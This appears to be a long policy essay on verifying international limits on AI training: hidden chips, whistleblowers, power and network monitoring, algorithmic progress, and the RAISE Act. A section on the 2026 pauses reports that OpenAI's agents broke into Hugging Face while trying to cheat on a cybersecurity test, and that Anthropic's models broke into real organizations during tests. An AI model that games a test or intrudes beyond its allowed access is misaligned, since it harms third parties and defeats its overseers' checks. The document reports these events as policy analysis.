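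Even a small share could be a lot of chips, because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The range would therefore run from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median in the same discussion is about 1.5 million, roughly the size of Colossus 2 in late 2026, before allowing for the chance that somebody later finds the project. One branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000. Alexander writes that investigators would find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a bad case than to the central estimate.

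Past smuggling suggests that the AI Futures range rests on optimistic assumptions about enforcement. Epoch's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world total, more than twice the top of that range. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the smuggled chips went to many buyers over two years and investigators found out about a good part of them. The supplement also assumes much stricter controls than the smugglers faced. But if the United States enforced an agreement no better than it has enforced its export rules, China could probably hide more than 1.4%.

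The one-year head start also affects how many chips a state could hide. According to IFP, Huawei stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory because plans for American export controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect. A government negotiating a treaty knows about it from the beginning and could start hiding chips more than a year ahead. Hiding chips years in advance would help less than it seems, though, because they would be a shrinking share of a fast-growing total.

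The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. It is very confident that no covert project in its scenario would still be hidden by 2040, partly because it expects better technology by then, including reliable lie detectors. Without such technology, it is less sure, but it still thinks somebody would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents.

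According to Alexander, the project also calculates that a hidden effort with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate depends on how many improvements in training methods reach the hidden effort from outside, which the project also considers an open question.

### Staff, contractors and paid informants

People can reveal a hidden project even when the chip records look correct. Somebody has to order the servers, install the power supply, replace broken parts and write the training software. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers, and two would monitor where AI researchers work.

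CNAS proposes paying people who report chip smuggling. The proposal is modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. At those rates, a $200 million penalty would bring a reward of $20 million to $60 million, far more than most employees could earn by keeping quiet. CNAS would also let private citizens sue smugglers on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

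Smaller projects have fewer potential informants because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, a small site employs fewer people and has a lower public profile. The formula for tutoring complaints also applies here. To use an invented figure, if each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will is 99% with 1,000 people, 39% with 100 and 5% with 10.

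These figures are too high for a project that controls information well. An electrician may know that a building needs 50 megawatts without knowing that it holds undeclared compute, so he isn't one of the 1,000. The people who do know may all have passed the same loyalty checks and fear the same punishment, so their decisions aren't independent.

Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers work best when a government is looking for offenders at home. An American employee can report a smuggler to the Commerce Department and collect a reward without leaving the country. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign government about a secret state project would risk a long prison sentence or worse, and would probably have to leave China first. A treaty could oblige both governments to protect whistleblowers, but a government that was secretly breaking the treaty would have little reason to protect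 them.

Smugglers also reveal more than a state project would. They need customers, and selling controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so brokers advertise online and even talk to reporters. A state project that took chips from a friendly company wouldn't need to advertise, so Epoch's 25% detection rate for smuggling may be too high for chips that a government hides for its own use. But a well-placed defector could reveal an entire state project, whereas an arrested smuggler can usually reveal only the chips he handled.

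## Telling banned training from permitted computing

Finding an AI data center proves much less than finding a bitcoin mine. Mining machines do nothing but mine, so an inspector who walks into a mine has found the offence. The chips in an AI data center could be training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating a protein. The operator can switch them from one job to another in minutes, and the room looks the same whichever job they are running.

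### Distinguishability and integration

Governments have faced this problem before with weapons. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, examines how the civilian uses of 24 military technologies affected attempts to agree on arms limits. It rates each technology on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. It depends on whether the two differ in appearance, development or deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its cost and range of uses.

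When banned and permitted uses of a technology look alike, inspectors need a closer look. This is dangerous for the country that allows it if the technology is closely tied to the rest of its army or economy, because inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Warships looked so different from cargo ships that the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspections. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make it for bombs, but states accepted nuclear inspectors because such plants reveal little about the rest of the army or economy.

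Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", where almost every attempt at an agreement failed. Anti-satellite weapons are one example. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, because spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections might reveal too much.

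The scales also fit the three activities here if "banned" replaces "military":

| Activity | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | High once an inspector is inside | Low, since the machines only mine |
| Private tutoring | Low, since lawful lessons look the same | High, since teaching is cheap and common |
| Frontier training | Low, since lawful work uses the same chips | High, since business, science and armed forces use AI |

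Each placement on the scale is open to dispute. A bitcoin mine can look like a data center from outside, and the graphics cards that once mined ether could also run games. Tutoring is highly integrated in the sense that people teach everywhere, but an inspector who visits a family's home learns no military or industrial secrets. The visit does intrude on the family's privacy, which the scale doesn't measure.

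Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect the signs of a military purpose to lie deep in a system's code, which states will refuse to show, and they suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Their argument is weaker for a limit on frontier training, because an inspector enforcing it has to learn how much computation went into a model, whatever the model's purpose. Frontier runs are also expensive and take place at few sites, which makes them more like nuclear plants. But those sites hold their owners' most valuable secrets and often serve customers too. Frontier training probably belongs in the dead zone today, but that could change if inspectors could check the computation without learning the secrets.

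### Declared and undeclared work

A RAND working paper tries to design such checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that owners of large AI clusters must declare their chips and what they run on them. The authority that checks the declarations, the verifier, then has to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The rules allowed that work.
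- The declared chips did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large cluster of undeclared chips.

If all four are true, no banned large-scale work can have taken place. A cheat needs only one to be false, and will choose the one the verifier checks worst. Suppose the verifier would catch a violation of any of the first three 90% of the time and a hidden cluster 30% of the time. A rational cheat builds the hidden cluster, so raising the 90% to 99% would barely help. The cheat could also split a violation into parts too small to notice, so Baker and colleagues suggest a lower reporting limit for each part than for the whole.

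If the rules only limit the size of a training run, it is simple to decide whether a run was allowed. A rule against dangerous models requires testing what a model can do, and those tests are still poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to get results that are informative about a model outside the test settings.

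### Power readings and network traffic

Measuring chips from outside is the least intrusive way to learn what they are doing. A large training run typically draws high, steady power for weeks, while demand for inference often rises and falls with customers' waking hours. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software trained on records from a computing center at MIT identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The software used measurements of the cluster's power draw and network traffic, and of how heavily the chips' processors and memory were being used.

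The operators in those records had no reason to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who makes training look like other work, and its accuracy falls when the training is spread across several cloud companies. Power readings alone are weaker evidence, because climate models and financial simulations can produce similar readings. Ansari found no published figure for how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm. Some training also uses little power. The run that produced BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly the same as 46 bitcoin machines.

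Even software that recognised training perfectly could not tell which training was banned, and most training would be lawful under a compute threshold. To enforce the threshold, the verifier has to add up the work the chips do, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, the other 3.6 million could be repairs and idle time, or 5,000 chips training in secret all month. The working paper defines large-scale use as thousands of chips over several months, so an error of 5% is too large at a site this big.

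Sensors could help a state detect banned training, because secret work would slow down the declared work or push power use above what the declared work needs. But a company could blame bad software for the slowdown, and nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate how fast a given job should run on a given cluster.

Power meters expose few secrets, though each side would want to take the other's meters apart to look for hidden spying equipment. Ansari rates the meters as ready for rough checks now. A network tap, which copies a sample of the data passing between chips, would give much better evidence but expose many more secrets, so the verifier would have to analyse the copies on a sealed computer that releases only a short result, such as pass or fail. Engineers still have to develop both the taps and the analysis, and the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips.

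In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour a check that doesn't require inspectors to read any data. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 2 terabytes, while an answer to a customer takes a few bytes per word. A connection that carries 1 megabyte a second could send out more than 100,000 words a second, but would need 23 days to send one set of corrections.

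Developers can compress the corrections, so inspectors would have to set the limit with a wide margin. They would also need access to the building to check that nobody had added a cable, but they wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment would need only minor changes.

### Running part of the work again

A verifier can also check a declared training run by repeating pieces of it. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, resumes training from it with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two should match closely but may differ slightly because computers can round numbers differently.

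The more pieces of a training run the verifier repeats, the more likely it is to find a false one, just as a tutor who teaches more families is more likely to draw a complaint. Repeating 60 pieces at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece if 5% are false, and a 45% chance if 1% are. These figures don't depend on the length of the run, so the verifier can save work by dividing it into smaller pieces. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 chips for 90 days and saves 10,000 checkpoints, which divide the run into 10,000 pieces. Repeating 60 of them would take 0.6% of the original computation, equivalent to running 600 chips for 90 days.

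The test shows that the declared work could have produced the declared model, but not that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier still needs to account for all their compute. A developer might also pass the test with fake checkpoints, and researchers are still working on ways to detect this.

Repeating the work exposes the weights, data and code, the secrets a developer most wants to protect, so the verifier would do it in a small data center that both sides trust. In the design by Baker and colleagues, the verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". The United States and China would each have to believe that the other had not tampered with the building or the machines.

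### Inspectors and chip records

Inspectors could start without new technology by counting the chips at a declared site and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate nuclear facilities but usually couldn't determine what went on inside without inspection. With AI, even an inspection may not be enough. Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that inspectors probably couldn't detect a banned training run unless the chips kept logs of their activity.

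Inspectors would learn more at the developer's offices, where they could interview staff, read training records and perhaps review code. These visits would also expose the most secrets, because inspectors remember what they read. In nuclear inspections, the host country's officials accompany inspectors at all times, which prevents theft but doesn't stop inspectors from learning secrets.

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that enough access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. That seems right for counting chips and checking cables, but less convincing for finding out what chips computed last month, because inspectors can learn that only from records or from people who might lie.

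Chips could produce records that are harder to falsify. Each chip would start only with approved software and sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a result. Secrets could stay in a protected part of the chip, which would release only the result of an agreed test. The UK's AI Security Institute has used an early form of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic.

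The suspect owns the chip and can attack its protections for months in private. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these protections. A flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch's ownership data at the same price would cost about $600 billion.

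A simpler device would only count operations. H100s already have such counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably alter the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that developing secure counters would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work began now, the counters would be ready sometime between 2032 and 2034 for use in a treaty.

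A government checking its own companies can begin sooner. Cloud companies already record, for billing, which customers used which chips, for how long and with how much power. Officials could require these companies to report unusually large jobs. The records don't cover developers that own their data centers, and a foreign government would have to trust whoever supplied the records.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

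All these checks depend on training and inference being different activities, but the two overlap in reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how developers improve their models. The model learns from its own scored attempts at a task, such as repairing a program, and the chips produce those attempts by running the model just as they would for a customer.

Producing a word takes roughly two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If the model makes eight attempts for each one it learns from, it spends 16 operations per weight on inference for every 6 on learning, so inference makes up 73% of the computation.

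A company could produce the attempts at a data center it had declared as serving customers, then send them as text to a smaller cluster that adjusts the weights. A monitor at the first site would correctly report inference. The slow connections described above would carry the text easily, although sending new weights back to the first site would take weeks unless the company compressed them. The verifier would have to follow the text to the second site to recognise the training.

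An agreement therefore has to state whether these attempts count as training. If they don't, developers can move most of the computation outside the limit. If they do, the verifier has to monitor inference too, and may have to handle customers' private conversations.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference. Companies already use the technology behind 15 of them, but he rates none as adequate against an operator with a state's resources. So a government could probably monitor inference at a company that cooperates, but could not rely on the same tools to catch a rival state.

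### The pauses of 2026

Two companies stopped some of their training in 2026, which gave outsiders a chance to find out how much they could observe. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

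Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organizations during tests, followed on 31 August. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, evaluation and any inference with tools for its most capable models.

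Outsiders learned of these pauses from the companies, and in August only after the pauses had begun. They probably couldn't have detected the pauses by watching the data centers, because the August pauses covered only some training and the companies could use the free chips for other work or for customers. Satellite images of fans and water vapour would have shown the data centers running either way. Even a full record of electricity use might have shown no change.

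It is unclear whether anyone has independently confirmed the pauses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, documented the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research and then began investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But explaining why agents attacked a company does not show which training jobs stopped afterwards. To check that, METR would have needed records from every cluster that could have run the training. The best reason to believe the companies is that many of their employees would have known if the announcements were false.

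### What became of the embedded evaluators

Evaluators working inside a company could check such an announcement. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which six firms agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

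Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide points to an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this does not describe all its talks. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information. Another person told Reuters that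 the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe this conflict between detection and disclosure in dealings between rival states, but here it arose between a company and evaluators it had invited in.

OpenAI also fired three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, colleagues who know of a broken promise may now be more reluctant to tell an evaluator.

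On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

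The blogger Zvi welcomes this work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but considers it far short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, so their task does not include confirming a pause.

METR comes closest, because it can sample checkpoints and training records from the run it is studying. If these are reliably dated, they could show when that run stopped and started, but not whether OpenAI was training another model on other chips at the same time.

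## How small or scattered a dangerous training run could become

Satellite imagery can be used to reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts if nobody hides them. But developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computation, so a run that needs a huge campus today may later fit in a building too small to be found reliably.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance falls. If a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the computation, algorithms have improved threefold in a year.

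### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The most familiar estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper whose first author is Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

error = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants, including *E*, the error that would remain however large the model became. The method treats a newer model as if it were larger and trained on more data than an older one of the same size. The rate of progress is the yearly growth that best fits past results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the required computation halved every 8.4 months,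 with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then fitted

capability = *k* × log(computation) + *b*

where *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Among the most capable models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the average *k* was 0.168, which gives about 6 times a year.

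This result depends heavily on *k*. To measure *k*, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the values of *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. If *b* rises by 0.3 a year, progress is 4.5 times a year at the higher value of *k* and 12 times at the lower. Including the uncertainty in *b* widens the range to 1 to 50 times a year.

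The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least computation so far. The median line implies that the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average based on the author's own weights implies a factor of 60. For the following year, the author forecast a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

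The studies differ partly because the 2024 paper covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, while MIRI also counts gains from later stages, such as reinforcement learning. Models trained to reason step by step use more computation every time they answer, so some of the computation apparently saved in training may only have moved to inference. Developers may also have tuned newer models to do well on tests. But MIRI's method estimates how little computation somebody needs to reach a capability that already exists, which is the right thing to measure for a hidden project.

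*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more estimates near the low end. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4x a year, and a study of the falling prices of open models estimated about 3x after adjusting for cheaper hardware. These only weakly support the 2024 figure, because the first is a guess and the second measures what it costs to use a model rather than to train one.

A small hidden project might gain less than any of these rates suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the improvement might come from better training data, which a hidden project would find harder to obtain than published papers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. It also suggests that much of the measured progress came from the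 growth of computing budgets, which rose about fourfold a year. If an agreement stopped training runs from growing, algorithms might also improve more slowly.

### A frontier run in a 10-megawatt building

Suppose someone hides 10,000 H100s at a 10-megawatt site and trains a model there for 100 days. Each chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of that:

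10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = 3.4 × 10^25 operations

The largest training run to date, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size is 14.6 times too big for the hidden site. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, the site will be able to train an equally capable model after log 14.6 ÷ log 3 = 2.4 years.

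Meanwhile other developers would be training larger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that computation for the largest runs has grown about 5 times a year. If that continued, the hidden site would always be reproducing an older capability:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Wait until the run fits | Growth of the largest runs in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.9 years | 500 times |
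| 3 times | 2.4 years | 50 times |
| 6 times | 1.5 years | 11 times |
| 20 times | 11 months | 4 times |

How much the last column should reassure a government depends on why it banned the training. If it wants to stop a rival from overtaking its own companies, a hidden site that is years behind is a small problem. But a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous even if better models existed elsewhere. If the ban worked on everyone else, the largest runs would stop growing and the hidden site would catch up.

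Companies already sell models at least as capable as Grok 4, so a government would probably set the threshold for its ban higher. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times larger than Grok 4's, would fit the same site after 6.6 years if efficiency improves threefold each year, or after 4.1 years if it improves sixfold. Enforcers therefore have more time if the first dangerous model needs a very large run, but nobody knows whether it will.

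Better chips would shorten the wait. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. If computing power per watt grew as fast and the owner could keep replacing his chips, the wait would fall from 2.4 years to 1.8. Tracking new chips can keep him from getting them, but he could still use better algorithms on the chips he already has.

### Why hidden sites are likely to defeat enforcement first

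Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs. Inspectors have to stop monitored chips from doing banned work, keep new chips inside the monitored system, and find chips that are already hidden. For each job, the paper looks for the size of run or site below which the controls stop working.

Inspectors at a monitored site can check each chip, however small the banned run is. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power and make sure it stays off. New chips come from a few factories, which governments can watch or close. Inspecting sites and controlling factories both become more expensive as smaller runs become dangerous and more people could carry one out, but there is no obvious point at which either would stop working.

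Small sites are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings, so chips hidden in them are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips will become impossible before the other enforcement tasks do.

The argument is about how each job changes with size, so it doesn't show which one is weakest now. It also assumes a working system for tracking chips and monitoring their use. Chip smuggling over the past few years suggests that tracking is still poor, and inspectors can't yet reliably tell banned training from permitted work. For now, someone evading the ban might do as well by diverting chips or filing a false declaration as by using a secret building.

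If governments managed to track new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But the same hidden chips can become more dangerous over time. In the example above, 10,000 chips would be too few to train a given model when the agreement was signed, but enough 2.4 years later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that a large enough number of untracked chips could undermine an agreement even if nearly all of the world's chips were easy to track.

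Barnett's paper lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. A country that refuses inspections can later accept them, but the paper rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make people forget a better training method once it is widely known.

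Algorithmic progress would force authorities to keep lowering the limit on training at monitored sites, and it would let sites too small to be monitored train dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, controlling hardware would probably no longer work at all. Barnett sees no clear warning sign before that point of no return, because nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do, so he wants governments to act early. He proposes, among other things, that small customers rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them, which would keep the hardware in a few large buildings.

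### What a limit of 16 chips would demand

Barnett also helped write the strictest proposal that sets a limit on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 operations. Every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored building.

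A limit of 10^24 operations is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in August 2025, took three times that much computation to train, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because nobody knows how much computation would be dangerous, and because they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved.

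Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set far higher limits, one at 10^25 operations and two at 10^27. The hidden 10-megawatt site would pass 10^24 operations in three days but would need eight years to reach 10^27. To reach 10^27 in two years, the owner would need about 40,000 H100s, which satellites would probably find unless he hid them well. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing the higher limit but very little in enforcing the lower one. However, the higher limit would have to come down as algorithms improved. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, a capability that now takes 10^27 operations would take 10^24 after 6.3 years.

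Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster that small would need about two years to break the main limit. That assumes the chips run at 50% of their top speed and calculate with shorter, less exact numbers, which doubles that top speed. Under the same assumptions, the earlier example would take 1.6 years instead of 2.4. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Scher and colleagues also didn't go lower because smaller clusters would be hard to find.

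The proposal includes a timetable for registering existing chips within each country:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by | Useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Interviews, offers to buy chips, sting operations |
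| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Required reports, offers to buy chips, sting operations |

The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need to complete a banned run if it started on the first day. But they conflict with the draft treaty, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The longer timetable is more believable for the smallest clusters.

Most owners of small clusters would be universities and companies with no reason to hide them. They could keep their chips but would have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. Finding owners who refused would be harder than finding small bitcoin mines, because a cluster of 16 H100s draws about a quarter as much power as the average mine raided in Malaysia and doesn't need to contact a mining pool.

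A foreign government would have fewer ways to look, since it couldn't easily run sting operations in another country. Scher and colleagues expect it to rely on chip sales records, information about the black market, and whistleblowers.

If the authorities missed one cluster of 16 chips, it would matter little at first because the cluster could do so little. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about five chips could do the same work after one year, and a single chip could do it after about two and a half. The authorities would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

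The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or efficient. Average efficiency gains, such as 3 times a year, can also hide sudden jumps. The 2024 paper on algorithmic progress estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar invention could make the treaty's limits obsolete with little warning.

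A ban on research would be hard to enforce for much the same reason as a ban on tutoring. Two people can discuss a better training method at a kitchen table, and a lawful conversation about computer science would look the same. But Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview. Researchers also have to test most ideas on chips. Inspectors would check that larger permitted runs used only approved methods, but they would miss small experiments on unmonitored chips.

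### One run across several sites

A developer can also divide a run among several sites. Epoch AI studied a hypothetical American company that needs 10 gigawatts of electricity for a run, more than any single site could easily get. The company builds data centers beside 23 gas power plants with spare capacity and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network costs about $410 million, which adds less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Waiting for data to travel between sites adds at most five days to a 100-day run.

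This arrangement wouldn't hide the run. Each site would draw between 300 and 800 megawatts, at least 30 times the size that satellites can reliably detect. The builders would also need permits to lay the fibre across several states, because ordinary internet connections would be far too slow. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power for it, because many connected sites are harder to run and have more points of failure.

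Such a run could still get around a badly written law, such as one that applied only to sites above 1 gigawatt. All 23 sites would be exempt, even though together they were training the largest model in the world. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast connection or work on the same job. An inspector would then have to find out how large each site is and which sites are connected.

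Small training sites are harder to detect than large ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could split a large run among small sites at extra cost, but that chip registries, whistleblowers and challenge inspections could together make such projects detectable again.

Barnett suggests that governments could respond by lowering the size at which monitoring starts. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, as China did to find bitcoin miners, though he warns that a skilled operator might disguise it.

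Dividing a run also gives investigators more places to find. If they had a 5% chance of discovering any one small site in a year, and the discoveries were independent, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20. Bitcoin miners face similar odds, but each mine can run without the others, so a raid on one doesn't stop the rest. The sites in a divided training run have to exchange results, and an investigator who finds one can follow its connections, suppliers and staff to the others.

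## What shutting down a data center stops and what it leaves

Suppose investigators have found a data center and can show that it is running a banned training job. A government on its own territory can end that job in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they leave for the developer to use again:

| Action | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the grid connection | Work that depends on grid power | On-site generators, chips, saved files |
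| Withdraw permits for turbines and generators | On-site power, if the owner obeys | Chips, saved files |
| Order the company to stop training | Its work at every site it controls | Its models and staff, other companies |
| Take custody of the chips | Any further use of those chips | Copied models, known methods, chips elsewhere |

Kuwait's electricity ministry stopped bitcoin miners by disconnecting their houses. A large AI site is harder to switch off from outside because it has backup generators and may also have its own power plant. Colossus 2 has its chips in Tennessee and its turbines in Mississippi, so officials might need both states to cooperate. Withdrawing a permit works only if the owner obeys, and xAI had more turbines at Colossus 1 than the available permits covered.

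An order to the company covers the most, because it applies to every site the company controls, including any that officials haven't found. Employees who continued the work would be knowingly breaking the law. But officials have to know which company to address, and a foreign government can't issue such an order.

### Laws that make developers known

New York's RAISE Act will require the largest AI developers to identify themselves by registering with the state. A company must register if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total number of operations. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to register, according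 to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

From that date, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a privately held company to name in its statement everyone who owns, or in the past five years has owned, at least 5% of it. The company must also name three contacts, file again at least every two years, and pay a share of the cost of its supervision. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

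Registration makes the developer legible, in Scott's sense, but not its hardware. Companies have to list their head office and their New York offices. They don't have to list data centers or chips, though the state may ask for more information. The registration section also doesn't require companies to get state approval before they train a model.

A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes. Over a year the penalty is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. Fines for violating New York's RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may also act against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

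Other duties give officials some view of work inside the company. Large developers must provide a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits. An auditor can check a company's statements against its records, whereas a register contains only what the company chose to file.

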